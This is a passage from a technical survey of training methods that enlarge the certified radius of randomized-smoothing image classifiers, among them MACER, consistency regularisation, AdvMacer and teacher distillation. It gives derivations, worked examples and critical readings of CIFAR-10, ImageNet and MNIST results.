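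On ImageNet, SmoothMix used one search step and one draw. Its average radius was 0.846 at σ = 0.5 and 1.047 at σ = 1, compared with 0.825 and 1.040 for SmoothAdv. With only 500 test images, the difference at σ = 1 is too small to count as an improvement. On MNIST at σ = 1, SmoothMix reached 1.820 with η = 5, and SmoothAdv reached 1.779. Five repetitions on MNIST gave standard deviations of about 0.002, so run-to-run variation does not explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures come from single runs.

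Jeong and colleagues tested the parts of the method on MNIST at σ = 1, where Gaussian training has an average radius of 1.620:

- **Reach of the search.** Limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the distance gave 1.723, 1.751, 1.778 and 1.788, and no limit gave 1.789. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted search is best. But eight steps of length 1 cannot go further than 8 anyway, so the experiment shows only that a longer reach helps up to that distance.
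- **Weight η.** Going from 4 to 16 raised certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 28.7% to 29.6%, but it lowered accuracy at r = 0 from 94.0% to 92.9% and the average radius from 1.820 to 1.812.
- **Noise draws m.** One draw gave 1.744, two gave 1.776, four gave 1.789 and eight gave 1.788.
- **Number of steps.** With αT fixed at 8, it made little difference whether the search took one long step or eight short ones.

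These experiments vary how far the search goes and how precisely it runs, but not the labels. Jeong and colleagues checked that a network trained with SmoothMix is better calibrated between clean and adversarial images, as their account predicts. They did not train on the same mixed images with the original hard labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reducing over-confidence rather than from training further away from the image.

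## Maximising the certified radius in the loss

SmoothAdv and SmoothMix increase the certified radius indirectly, by moving some of the training points. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), short for "maximising the certified radius", instead puts the formula for the radius into the loss. It needs no search for adversarial examples and trains on Gaussian draws around the original images, as in Gaussian training.

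### Splitting the certified error

Fix a target radius r, and let R(x) be the certified radius of the smoothed classifier g at x. The certified error of an image is 0 if g labels it correctly with a radius of at least r, and 1 otherwise. Averaged over the test set, it equals one minus the certified accuracy at r. An image can fail because g gives it the wrong label, or because g gives it the right label with too small a radius. Both cannot happen at once, so the certified error is a sum:

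1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and R(x) < r].

Zhai and colleagues call the two terms the classification error and the robustness error. Each is a step function that gradient descent cannot minimise, so each needs a surrogate. Zhai and colleagues require each surrogate to be an upper bound on the error it replaces, so that a low loss guarantees a low error. It should also be differentiable in the weights and numerically stable, meaning that neither the loss nor its gradient becomes unmanageably large.

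The training objective uses cross-entropy as a surrogate for the classification error. If the correct class does not have the highest probability, its probability is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. That is 1 with base-2 logarithms but only 0.69 with natural ones, so natural-log cross-entropy must be multiplied by 1.44 to be an upper bound on the classification error.

For the robustness error they use a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line as the radius grows and stays at zero beyond a threshold:

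λ · max{ r + τ − R(x), 0 } · 1[g(x) = y], with τ > 0 and λ ≥ 1/τ.

The proof that this is an upper bound takes two lines:

- If the robustness error is 0, the hinge is at least as large because it is never negative.
- If the robustness error is 1, then g(x) = y and R(x) < r, so the hinge exceeds λτ, which is at least 1.

The loss depends on r and τ only through their sum, so training does not fix a single target radius. In the CIFAR-10 runs at σ = 0.25, r + τ is 1 and λ is 12. The margin τ can then be as small as 1/12, so the same hinge bounds the robustness error at every radius up to about 0.92.

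### Replacing votes with averaged probabilities

The radius depends on p_y, which a training step has to estimate from m noisy copies of the image. The true p_y varies smoothly with the weights, but counting the correct predictions gives no usable gradient. A tiny change in the weights shifts the class scores slightly but almost never changes the top class on any of the m copies, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero.

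MACER therefore uses the soft smoothed classifier, which averages probabilities, as SmoothAdv's search does. The probabilities come from a softmax with an extra parameter β, the inverse temperature:

s_c(x) = exp(β F_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(β F_k(x)).

Write S_c(x) for the average of s_c over Gaussian noise around x, and b for the class with the highest average apart from y. When the soft classifier is right, its certified radius is

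R(x) = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(S_y(x)) − Φ⁻¹(S_b(x)) ).

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula with averaged probabilities in place of vote shares. It holds because Φ⁻¹(S_c) can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. The correct class's value can fall by that much while a rival's rises by the same amount, so their order cannot change unless 2‖δ‖/σ exceeds the gap between the two values.

The certificate applies to the soft classifier, which averages predicted probabilities, rather than to the one that takes a majority vote. Zhai and colleagues use the soft classifier only for training and still certify by counting votes with CERTIFY. When they certified their models both ways, counting votes consistently gave larger radii, partly because the available confidence bound for averages is looser.

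A larger β brings the two classifiers closer together. Suppose there are only two classes, and an ordinary softmax (β = 1) gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. At β = 16 the same scores give it 0.9985, and as β goes to infinity the output becomes a vote of 0 or 1. But the softmax also becomes flat everywhere except near ties, so a very large β makes the gradient vanish again.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, object that soft smoothing rules out many good base classifiers. For instance, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy classifies every copy correctly, but its soft radius at β = 1 is only 0.25σ. At β = 16 the radius is nearly 3σ, so the high inverse temperature answers much of this objection. Jeong and Shin also plotted the network's outputs on noisy copies of an MNIST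 image and found that the gaps between scores were much larger and more variable with MACER than with their own method.

### How the threshold limits the gradient

The certified radius rises ever more steeply as the probability approaches 1, so maximising it directly would produce very large gradients on the easiest images. It can also fail because single-precision arithmetic rounds a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, where the radius is infinite.

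The hinge removes these images. Let ξ = Φ⁻¹(S_y) − Φ⁻¹(S_b), so that R = σξ/2, and let γ = 2(r + τ)/σ. The hinge is (λσ/2) max{γ − ξ, 0}, and its gradient is nonzero only when ξ is below γ. Since S_b is at most 1 − S_y, ξ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(S_y), so an image with an active hinge must have Φ⁻¹(S_y) below γ/2.

Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, so S_y must be below Φ(4), or about 0.99997, and the slope of Φ⁻¹ there stays below 7,500. The runner-up's probability cannot reach zero either, because with C classes it is at least (1 − S_y)/(C − 1). The corresponding threshold on the radius is 4σ, just above CERTIFY's usual ceiling of about 3.8σ, so the cut-off excludes almost no radii that CERTIFY could certify.

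### The algorithm, with one image worked through

One training step treats each image x with label y as follows:

1. Draw m noisy copies of x and compute the softmax outputs for each.
2. Average the outputs over the copies to get an estimate ŝ_c for every class c.
3. If ŝ_y is the highest average, find the runner-up b and compute ξ̂ = Φ⁻¹(ŝ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ŝ_b).
4. Update the weights to reduce −log ŝ_y, plus (λσ/2) max{γ − ξ̂, 0} if the image passed the test in step 3.

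The cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the average, as SmoothAdv's search does, whereas Gaussian training averages the logarithms. On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues used m = 16 noise draws, γ = 8 and β = 16, with λ = 12 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 they started with λ = 0 and raised it to 12 after lowering the learning rate. On ImageNet they used only two draws, with λ = 6 at σ = 0.25 and λ = 3 at the higher noise levels. They found that training stayed stable when they applied the large β only to the hinge.

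For a small example, take σ = 0.25, λ = 12, γ = 8, four noisy copies of a cat and three classes, with the same softmax outputs in both terms:

| Noisy copy | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Cat has the highest average, so the hinge applies, with dog as the runner-up. The gap is ξ̂ = 0.84 + 0.92 = 1.76, which corresponds to a radius of 0.125 × 1.76 = 0.22. The cross-entropy is −log 0.80 = 0.22, and the hinge is 1.5 × (8 − 1.76) = 9.36. (Votes would give cat a share of 0.75 and a radius of 0.17.)

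Raising cat's average lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 1.25 and the hinge at a rate of 5.4, so the hinge has about four times the influence on the update. If cat's average were 0.99, the rates would be 1.01 and 56. The hinge therefore gives more weight to inputs with higher averages, which is the reverse of Gaussian training.

If the averages were instead 0.45 for cat and 0.50 for dog, the soft classifier would be wrong, the hinge term would be zero and the loss would be only 0.80. An image that is only just classified correctly has a loss of more than 12, so the loss falls sharply when the network gets that image wrong. This drop does not directly lead gradient descent to misclassify images, because the slopes on both sides of the tie favour the correct class. But once an image is misclassified, only the cross-entropy term pushes the network towards the correct class.

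### Which images and draws contribute

The hinge changes how much each image contributes to the update but does not change the noisy copies. Its effect depends on β and m. If an ordinary softmax would give the correct class a probability of 0.7 against a single rival on one copy, the softmax with β = 16 gives it almost 1. If this holds for all sixteen copies, ξ̂ exceeds 8 and the hinge is zero. An image therefore contributes mainly when at least one copy is misclassified or nearly so.

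For an image with p_y = 0.99, at least one of sixteen noisy copies is misclassified in about 15% of training steps, and for p_y = 0.999 in under 2%. When one copy is misclassified, the average is near 15/16, where the slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 8, far below the extreme values it reaches close to 1. MACER gives rare errors more weight but does not make them more common, whereas SmoothAdv moves the image to where errors are more frequent.

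Zhai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 fit this account. At σ = 0.5 and λ = 12, the ACR was 0.306 with one draw, 0.589 with two and 0.712 with sixteen. With one draw, the hinge applies only to copies that are already correct, and the ACR is lower than the 0.491 from Gaussian training. At σ = 0.25, raising β from 1 to 16 increased the ACR from 0.513 to 0.556, but raising β to 64 reduced the ACR to 0.517. Lowering γ to 2, which puts the threshold at a radius of 0.25, gave an ACR of 0.455.

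Increasing λ trades accuracy on unaltered images for larger certified radii. At σ = 0.5, increasing λ from 0 to 16 lowered accuracy at r = 0 from 69% to 60% and raised certified accuracy at r = 1.5 from 6% to 21%.

The runs with λ = 0 also show how much the hinge adds. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian training had an ACR of 0.416, MACER without the hinge 0.488 and full MACER 0.556. About half of the gain therefore came from the extra draws, the different cross-entropy and the longer training. At σ = 0.5, the ACRs were 0.491, 0.515 and 0.726, so the hinge accounted for nine-tenths of the gain.

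### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results

For each noise level, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with the SmoothAdv model that had the highest ACR among those that Salman and colleagues released. This is a stronger baseline than SmoothAdv with one fixed search limit. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Noise level | Training | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
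| σ = 0.25 | Gaussian | 75 | 43 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.416 |
| | SmoothAdv | 74 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| | MACER | 81 | 59 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 |
| σ = 0.50 | Gaussian | 65 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 0.491 |
| | SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 0.709 |
| | MACER | 66 | 53 | 46 | 38 | 19 | 0 | 0.726 |
| σ = 1.00 | Gaussian | 47 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 14 | 5 | 0.458 |
| | SmoothAdv | 45 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 0.787 |
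| | MACER | 45 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 0.792 |

MACER clearly beats Gaussian training. Its ACR is only slightly higher than SmoothAdv's, but the radii are distributed quite differently at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 0.5, MACER is 16 points more accurate than SmoothAdv at r = 0 and 10 points less accurate at r = 1.5.

The small differences in ACR are not reliable. At σ = 0.5, setting γ to 12, 14 and 16 gave ACRs of 0.712, 0.634 and 0.695, an irregular pattern that suggests considerable variation between training runs. Zhai and colleagues also appear to have chosen λ based on its test results. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) later reported an ACR of 0.529 for MACER at σ = 0.25, below SmoothAdv's 0.544.

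On ImageNet, MACER's ACR was 0.544, 0.831 and 1.008 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.528, 0.815 and 1.003 for SmoothAdv and 0.470, 0.720 and 0.863 for Gaussian training. The pattern across radii was similar. At σ = 0.5, MACER's certified accuracy was 64% at r = 0 and 31% at r = 1.5, while SmoothAdv's was 54% and 37%.

### Training time

Zhai and colleagues timed the σ = 0.25 models on the same machine, using one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

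| Dataset | Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 |
| | SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 |
| | MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 2,155 | 90 | 53.9 | 0.470 |
| | SmoothAdv | 7,724 | 90 | 193.1 | 0.528 |
| | MACER | 3,537 | 120 | 117.9 | 0.544 |

The claim that MACER takes 39% less time than adversarial training comes from the ImageNet totals. On CIFAR-10 the reduction is only 26%, because MACER trained for almost three times as many epochs. Each MACER epoch takes sixteen times as long as an epoch of Gaussian training, as expected with sixteen noisy copies per image.

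A shorter run is better evidence of MACER's speed. After 150 epochs and 21 hours, MACER had an ACR of 0.531 at σ = 0.25 and 0.712 at σ = 0.5. These were about the same as SmoothAdv's results and took a quarter of the time. But the SmoothAdv model in the CIFAR-10 timing used ten search steps and eight draws, one of the most compute-intensive settings that Salman and colleagues tried.

The hinge is also used outside image classification because it requires less computation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) describes adding it to reinforcement learning because SmoothAdv would have roughly doubled the computation needed for training. The hinge can take large values, so the training recipe applies it in a separate small step after the main update.

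### AdvMacer

MACER changes the loss and SmoothAdv changes the training points, so the two combine easily. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2023) calls the combination AdvMacer. AdvMacer uses SmoothAdv's search to find an adversarial image x̂ within a distance ε of x, then computes both terms of MACER's loss on noisy copies of x̂.

SmoothAdv trains the network to label x̂ correctly, and AdvMacer also trains it to do so with a large radius. If the soft radius at x̂ is R, the radius at x is at least R − ε, and usually larger, because x̂ comes from a search for a point where the classifier does worse. The hinge still applies only when the label at x̂ is correct. Without that condition, training could enlarge a certified ball of the wrong class and leave less room for the ball around x.

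Liu and colleagues certified the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and reported these average radii:

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.541 | 0.735 | 0.758 | 15.5, 15.5 and 8 |
| MACER, run again | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.768 | 32.8 at each level |
| AdvMacer | 0.554 | 0.742 | 0.794 | 15.5, 15.5 and 8 |

AdvMacer has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at every noise level with the same training time, and is about 2 points more accurate at r = 0. The gains in ACR are small for a test on 500 images, where an average radius at σ = 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.02. The error in the difference between two models is smaller because both were tested on the same images, but it does not include variation between training runs. The timings also weaken the claim that MACER is fast, since SmoothAdv with two search steps took at most half as long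 to train.

AdvMacer's advantage over MACER depends on which MACER figures one uses. Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for MACER, 0.556, 0.726 and 0.792, are close to AdvMacer's. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues obtained 0.537, 0.837 and 0.989 with AdvMacer but only 0.438, 0.628 and 0.634 with MACER. Those MACER figures are lower than Zhai and colleagues' figures for Gaussian training, so the reruns probably did not reproduce MACER properly. Compared with Zhai and colleagues' ImageNet figures for MACER, AdvMacer is ahead at σ = 0.5 and behind at the other two noise levels. Its advantage in speed is more convincing, since it trains on CIFAR-10 in between a quarter and a half of MACER's time on the same type of graphics card.

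## Adding a regulariser to Gaussian training

A regulariser is an extra term in a training loss that favours some general property of the network, such as small weights or stable predictions. Regularisers can enlarge the certified radius with less computation than SmoothAdv, which searches for adversarial examples, or MACER, which draws sixteen noise samples per image. The noisy copies are still centred on the original image, as in Gaussian training, and only the loss changes.

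### Stability training

Li and colleagues, who had improved the first guarantee for randomized smoothing, also proposed stability training in 2019. It ties the network's prediction on a noisy copy to its prediction on the clean image. For an image x with label y and a noise draw z, Jeong and Shin write the loss as

CE( s(x), y ) + λ · CE( s(x), s(x + z) ),

where s and CE are the softmax probabilities and cross-entropy, as in SmoothMix, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Only the clean image is compared with the true label. The noisy copy learns its label indirectly, by having to agree with the network's prediction on the clean image.

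Stability training does no better than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin tried five values of λ at each noise level and kept the best. The ACR was 0.421 at σ = 0.25 and 0.521 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.424 and 0.525 for Gaussian training. With λ at 5 or more, the network classified about 10% of the images correctly at every radius it could certify, which suggests that it gave every image the same label. On MNIST at σ = 1, stability training had a slightly higher ACR than Gaussian training, 1.634 against 1.620.

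Jeong and Shin attribute the weak results to stability training requiring the network to do well on both the clean image x and the noisy copy x + z. CERTIFY queries the network only on noisy copies, so the capacity used for accuracy on clean images does not improve the certificate.

### The consistency loss

Consistency regularisation drops the clean image and compares noisy copies with each other. Take m noise draws z₁, …, z_m and let ŝ(x) be the average of the m softmax vectors s(x + zᵢ). The full loss is

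L = (1/m) Σᵢ [ CE( s(x + zᵢ), y ) + λ · KL( ŝ(x) ‖ s(x + zᵢ) ) ] + η · H( ŝ(x) ).

The cross-entropy term is the ordinary Gaussian training loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c/q_c), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The KL term penalises each noisy prediction for differing from the average. H is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the network could make its predictions agree by giving every class the same probability on every input.

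Jeong and Shin use m = 2 and η = 0.5 in almost all their experiments and adjust only λ. The method needs at least two noise draws, because with one draw the average equals the single prediction and the divergence is always zero.

Here is the loss for two draws and two classes with λ = 10 and η = 0.5. The first two columns give the probability of the correct class on each noisy copy:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Cross-entropy | 10 × divergence | 0.5 × entropy | Total |
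|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 3.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

The first two rows have the same average probability, 0.6, but the base classifier mislabels one of the two copies in the first row and neither in the second. A method that uses only average probabilities cannot distinguish these cases, but the consistency loss is four times higher for the first.

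In the third row the network is wrong on both copies, yet the loss is less than half the loss in the first row. The divergence and the entropy do not depend on the true label, so they reward agreement on any class, and only the cross-entropy pushes the network towards the correct class.

### Why agreement between draws raises p_A

Jeong and Shin start from the same split of the certified error as MACER. Dropping the requirement of a correct label from the robustness error can only increase it, so for a smoothed classifier g and a target radius r it is at most

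1[ P( f(x + z) = g(x) ) < Φ(r/σ) ].

If the network's output is the same for every noise draw, the probability inside the brackets is 1 and the bound is zero for every r. The robustness error is then zero, even if the network is not confident.

Real networks agree only partly, and a simple model shows the effect. Let M be the log-probability of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, so that a noisy copy is classified correctly when M is positive. Suppose that M follows a normal distribution over the noise, with mean a and standard deviation b. Then p_y = Φ(a/b), and for positive a the certified radius is

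R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_y) = σ a/b.

Halving the spread of M increases the radius as much as doubling its mean. At σ = 0.5 with a = 1, reducing b from 1 to 0.5 raises p_y from 0.84 to 0.977 and the radius from 0.5 to 1.0. Jeong and Shin's plots for an MNIST image fit this, since the values of M are lower but more uniform under consistency training than under the other methods.

If a is negative, the same reduction in spread makes the network misclassify more copies. Consistency should therefore increase the radius of images that the network already gets right on most copies and make the others harder to correct.

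### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST at σ = 1, Jeong and Shin report the following certified accuracies in per cent:

| Training | r = 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 96.4 | 79.9 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 1.620 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 95.0 | 79.7 | 41.7 | 20.3 | 1.740 |
| SmoothAdv | 95.8 | 80.8 | 43.3 | 22.2 | 1.779 |
| SmoothAdv + consistency | 94.2 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 1.819 |

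Consistency adds 0.12 to the ACR of Gaussian training and 0.04 to that of SmoothAdv. The standard deviations over five repetitions were about 0.002, so random variation cannot explain either gain. Almost all of the improvement is at large radii, and accuracy at r = 0 falls by about 1.5 points in both cases.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are larger. The table gives the ACR at each noise level, using the better λ where Jeong and Shin list two:

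| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 |
| MACER | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| SmoothAdv, best released model | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| SmoothAdv + consistency | 0.548 | 0.726 | 0.816 |

At σ = 0.5, adding consistency regularisation to Gaussian training raises certified accuracy at r = 1.5 from 8.3% to 22.8% and lowers it by only 1.4 points at r = 0. The extra noise draw probably accounts for little of this gain, because when Zhai and colleagues trained with sixteen draws and no hinge, the ACR at this noise level was only 0.515.

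The best SmoothAdv model has nearly the same ACR as Gaussian training with consistency, but its accuracy is spread very differently across radii. It certifies 29.1% of inputs at r = 1.5 and classifies only 53.1% correctly at r = 0, compared with 64.3% for the consistency model. Adding consistency to SmoothAdv shifts accuracy further from small radii to large ones. At σ = 1, accuracy at r = 0 drops from 45.6% to 41.7%, while certified accuracy at r = 2.25 rises from 14.9% to 17.3%.

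MACER's figures here are lower than those Zhai and colleagues published, although Jeong and Shin used the released models. Jeong and Shin attribute the difference to the test images, since they certified all 10,000 and Zhai and colleagues certified 500. The CIFAR-10 figures come from single runs, so gaps of about 0.01 are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, adding consistency regularisation to Gaussian training raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.822, close to SmoothAdv's 0.825. At σ = 1, it raised the ACR from 0.875 to 0.982, while SmoothAdv reached 1.040.

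### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Jeong and Shin varied the parts of the loss on MNIST at σ = 1:

- **Weight λ.** The ACR was 1.714 at λ = 1, peaked at 1.740 at λ = 5 and slipped to 1.720 at λ = 20. It then fell to 1.226 at λ = 25 and 0.456 at λ = 50.
- **Noise draws m.** Two draws gave 1.740, four gave 1.756 and eight gave 1.762.
- **Form of the penalty.** With λ = 5, the squared difference between two noisy predictions gave 1.732, and the divergence without the entropy term gave 1.729.

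Most of the gain therefore comes from penalising disagreement, whatever the exact formula. Jeong and Shin emphasise the entropy term, but at λ = 5 it adds only about 0.01 to the ACR. At λ = 50, the divergence alone still gave an ACR of 1.707, but adding the entropy term made the network collapse. It then classified 15% of images correctly at r = 0 and still certified 9% at r = 3.5. The collapse probably happened because the entropy term penalises uncertain predictions, so when λ is very large, the easiest way to be consistent is to give nearly every image the same confident label.

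On CIFAR-10, they tested whether the settings carry over to other networks. At σ = 0.5, consistency regularisation with λ = 10 unchanged had an ACR of 0.686 on a 20-layer residual network and 0.661 on DenseNet-40, compared with 0.524 and 0.494 for Gaussian training. SmoothAdv with its standard settings was slightly better than consistency on both networks, at 0.692 and 0.671. With the settings that had worked best on the 110-layer network, SmoothAdv was slightly below consistency, at 0.682 and 0.659.

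The low cost is the strongest argument for the method. Jeong and Shin trained all the CIFAR-10 models at σ = 0.5 on the same type of graphics card:

| Training | ACR | Memory | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.525 | 2.9 GB | 4.6 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 0.720 | 2.9 GB | 8.7 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 9.4 GB | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.717 | 3.0 GB | 23.1 |

Two draws take about twice as long as one, but the method requires no search. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* later used the link between consistency and robustness to motivate one of its losses.

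### Learning from a robust teacher

A network that is already robust, the teacher, can also provide the training signal for a new one, the student. The teacher's weights stay fixed while the student learns to reproduce the teacher's softmax outputs on noisy copies of the training images.

Write t_y(x + z) for the teacher's probability of the correct class and s_y(x + z) for the student's. The aim is a high average s_y, since the student then tends to label noisy copies correctly. Because t_y is never negative,

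E_z[ s_y(x + z) ] ≥ −E_z[ t_y(x + z) − s_y(x + z) ],

so closing the gap to the teacher raises a lower bound on the student's average probability. The bound is a weak justification. It would favour a student that exceeds the teacher just as much as it favours one that catches up, so it does not explain why matching the teacher should work better than training on the true label. The teacher's outputs do contain more information than the label, because they show how confident a robust network is on each noisy copy.

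A training step takes little more computation than a step of Gaussian training, since it adds one forward pass through the teacher and requires no search. Training the student takes roughly a seventh of SmoothMix's computation, with one noise draw, a teacher of the same size, and 200 epochs for the student against 150 for SmoothMix. This figure excludes training the teacher, so the reduction matters most when a teacher already exists or is used for several students.

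On CIFAR-10, the students keep nearly all of the teacher's average certified radius (ACR). A SmoothMix teacher at σ = 0.5 had an ACR of 0.725, and three convolutional students of different designs reached 0.732, 0.743 and 0.739. Training the same three networks directly with SmoothMix gave 0.687, 0.742 and 0.716. A vision transformer, which is harder to train for robustness, reached 0.653 as a student and 0.515 when trained directly.

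A student that could outperform its teacher may gain more from direct training. In an ImageNet test, the teacher's ACR was 0.799 and the student's was 0.788, but training the student's architecture directly with SmoothMix gave an ACR of 0.877.

### A penalty for the worst-served class

Overall certified accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty meant to help the class with the lowest accuracy. The penalty comes from a generalisation bound, which limits the error on new data by a quantity measured on the training data plus a term for the network's complexity.

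The measured quantity comes from the confusion matrix C. Its entry C_ij is the share of training images of class j that the smoothed classifier labels as class i, and the diagonal is zero. The entries in column j add up to the error rate of class j, so the worst-class error is the largest column sum. With high probability over the training set, the bound has the form

worst-class error on new images ≤ μ · ‖C‖₂ + complexity term.

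Here ‖C‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which C can stretch a vector, and μ is at most the square root of the number of classes. The complexity term shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images, and it grows with the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices.

Jin and colleagues call the spectral norm ‖C‖₂ the largest eigenvalue, but for a confusion matrix the two can differ. Suppose a classifier labels 40% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats. The spectral norm is 0.4, which equals the worst-class error. The largest eigenvalue is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, which does not bound the worst-class error even when multiplied by √2 (0.28). The training method uses the spectral norm, so the mistake is mainly in the terminology.

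Jin and colleagues simulated random confusion matrices and found μ close to 1, which would make the bound tight. But errors in random matrices are spread fairly evenly over the classes. If all the errors fall on one class out of ten and are spread equally over the other nine labels, μ must be 3. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, while the experiments use convolutional ones. The theorem is therefore best read as motivation for the penalty.

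Training alternates between two steps:

1. Once per epoch, estimate C with 100 noise draws and compute G = uvᵀ, where u and v are the left and right singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value. G_ij is the rate at which ‖C‖₂ grows with C_ij.
2. For an image of class j that falls in cell (i, j), add G_ij · KL( s(x + z) + γ(1 − y) ‖ y ) to the Gaussian training loss, where y is now the label as a vector with a single 1 and γ = 0.1 is a margin.

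In the cats-and-dogs example, G is 1 for cats labelled as dogs and 0 for dogs labelled as cats, so the penalty acts only on the misclassified cats. As written, the divergence is infinite whenever a wrong class has positive probability, because y contains zeros. A working version needs a finite replacement such as cross-entropy, which Jin and colleagues mention as an alternative.

They fine-tuned the networks of Cohen and colleagues and of Salman and colleagues for ten epochs and certified 50 CIFAR-10 test images per class. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy in per cent was:

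| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Overall, r = 0.25 | Worst class, r = 0.25 | Overall, r = 0.5 | Worst class, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | None | 60.0 | 32 | 42.8 | 20 |
| | FAAL | 60.2 | 36 | 43.0 | 22 |
| | Eigenvalue penalty | 60.0 | 42 | 43.8 | 24 |
| SmoothAdv | None | 63.4 | 36 | 50.0 | 22 |
| | FAAL | 62.8 | 40 | 49.2 | 24 |
| | Eigenvalue penalty | 63.2 | 42 | 50.0 | 28 |

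FAAL is an earlier method for making adversarial training fairer between classes. In this table, the eigenvalue penalty raises worst-class accuracy by 4 to 10 points and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. With 50 images per class, these gains amount to two to five images, and a single worst-class figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Gains at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.5 make a real effect more likely, but its size is very uncertain.

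On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst class from 26% to 32% at r = 0 and from 12% to 18% at r = 0.05. Overall accuracy rose by less than a point. Jin and colleagues chose the worst class from the original model's results and tracked only that class. Another class may have become the worst after fine-tuning, so these results do not show that the lowest class accuracy rose.

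### Noise on the weights as well as the inputs

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that takes its vote over random weights as well as random inputs. For each vote it adds Gaussian noise u to the weights and z to the image, both with standard deviation σ, and it returns the most frequent class. The certified radius they use is

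R = σ √( −2 ln( 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)² ) ),

where p_A and p_B are now shares of these votes. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 this gives 1.80σ, whereas the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.33σ. The older formula should apply here too. For a fixed noisy image, averaging over the weights gives each class a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula also holds for averaged probabilities. The reported radii are therefore probably smaller than they need to be.

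Their bound limits the error of this classifier on new data, even when an adversary moves each input by up to its certified radius. The bound is the training error plus a complexity term, and the proof covers binary classification. Both the complexity term and the radius depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. When these norms are smaller, noise on the weights changes the output less, so the theory allows a larger σ and therefore a larger radius.

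Computing the norm of every layer during training is expensive, so Jin and colleagues penalise something easier. The spectral norm of a matrix W with rows w₁, w₂, … satisfies

‖W‖₂² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|.

Weight decay already keeps the rows short, which leaves the cosines of the angles between them. To find these, Jin and colleagues remove the nonlinear parts of the network, so that it becomes a single matrix W. Output i on a noisy image is then wᵢ · (x + z), and two outputs have covariance σ² wᵢ · wⱼ. Dividing by their standard deviations, σ‖wᵢ‖ and σ‖wⱼ‖, leaves exactly the cosine. The correlations between outputs over the noise thus reveal the angles between the rows, and the loss becomes

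CE( s(x + z), y ) + α Σᵢⱼ |ρᵢⱼ|,

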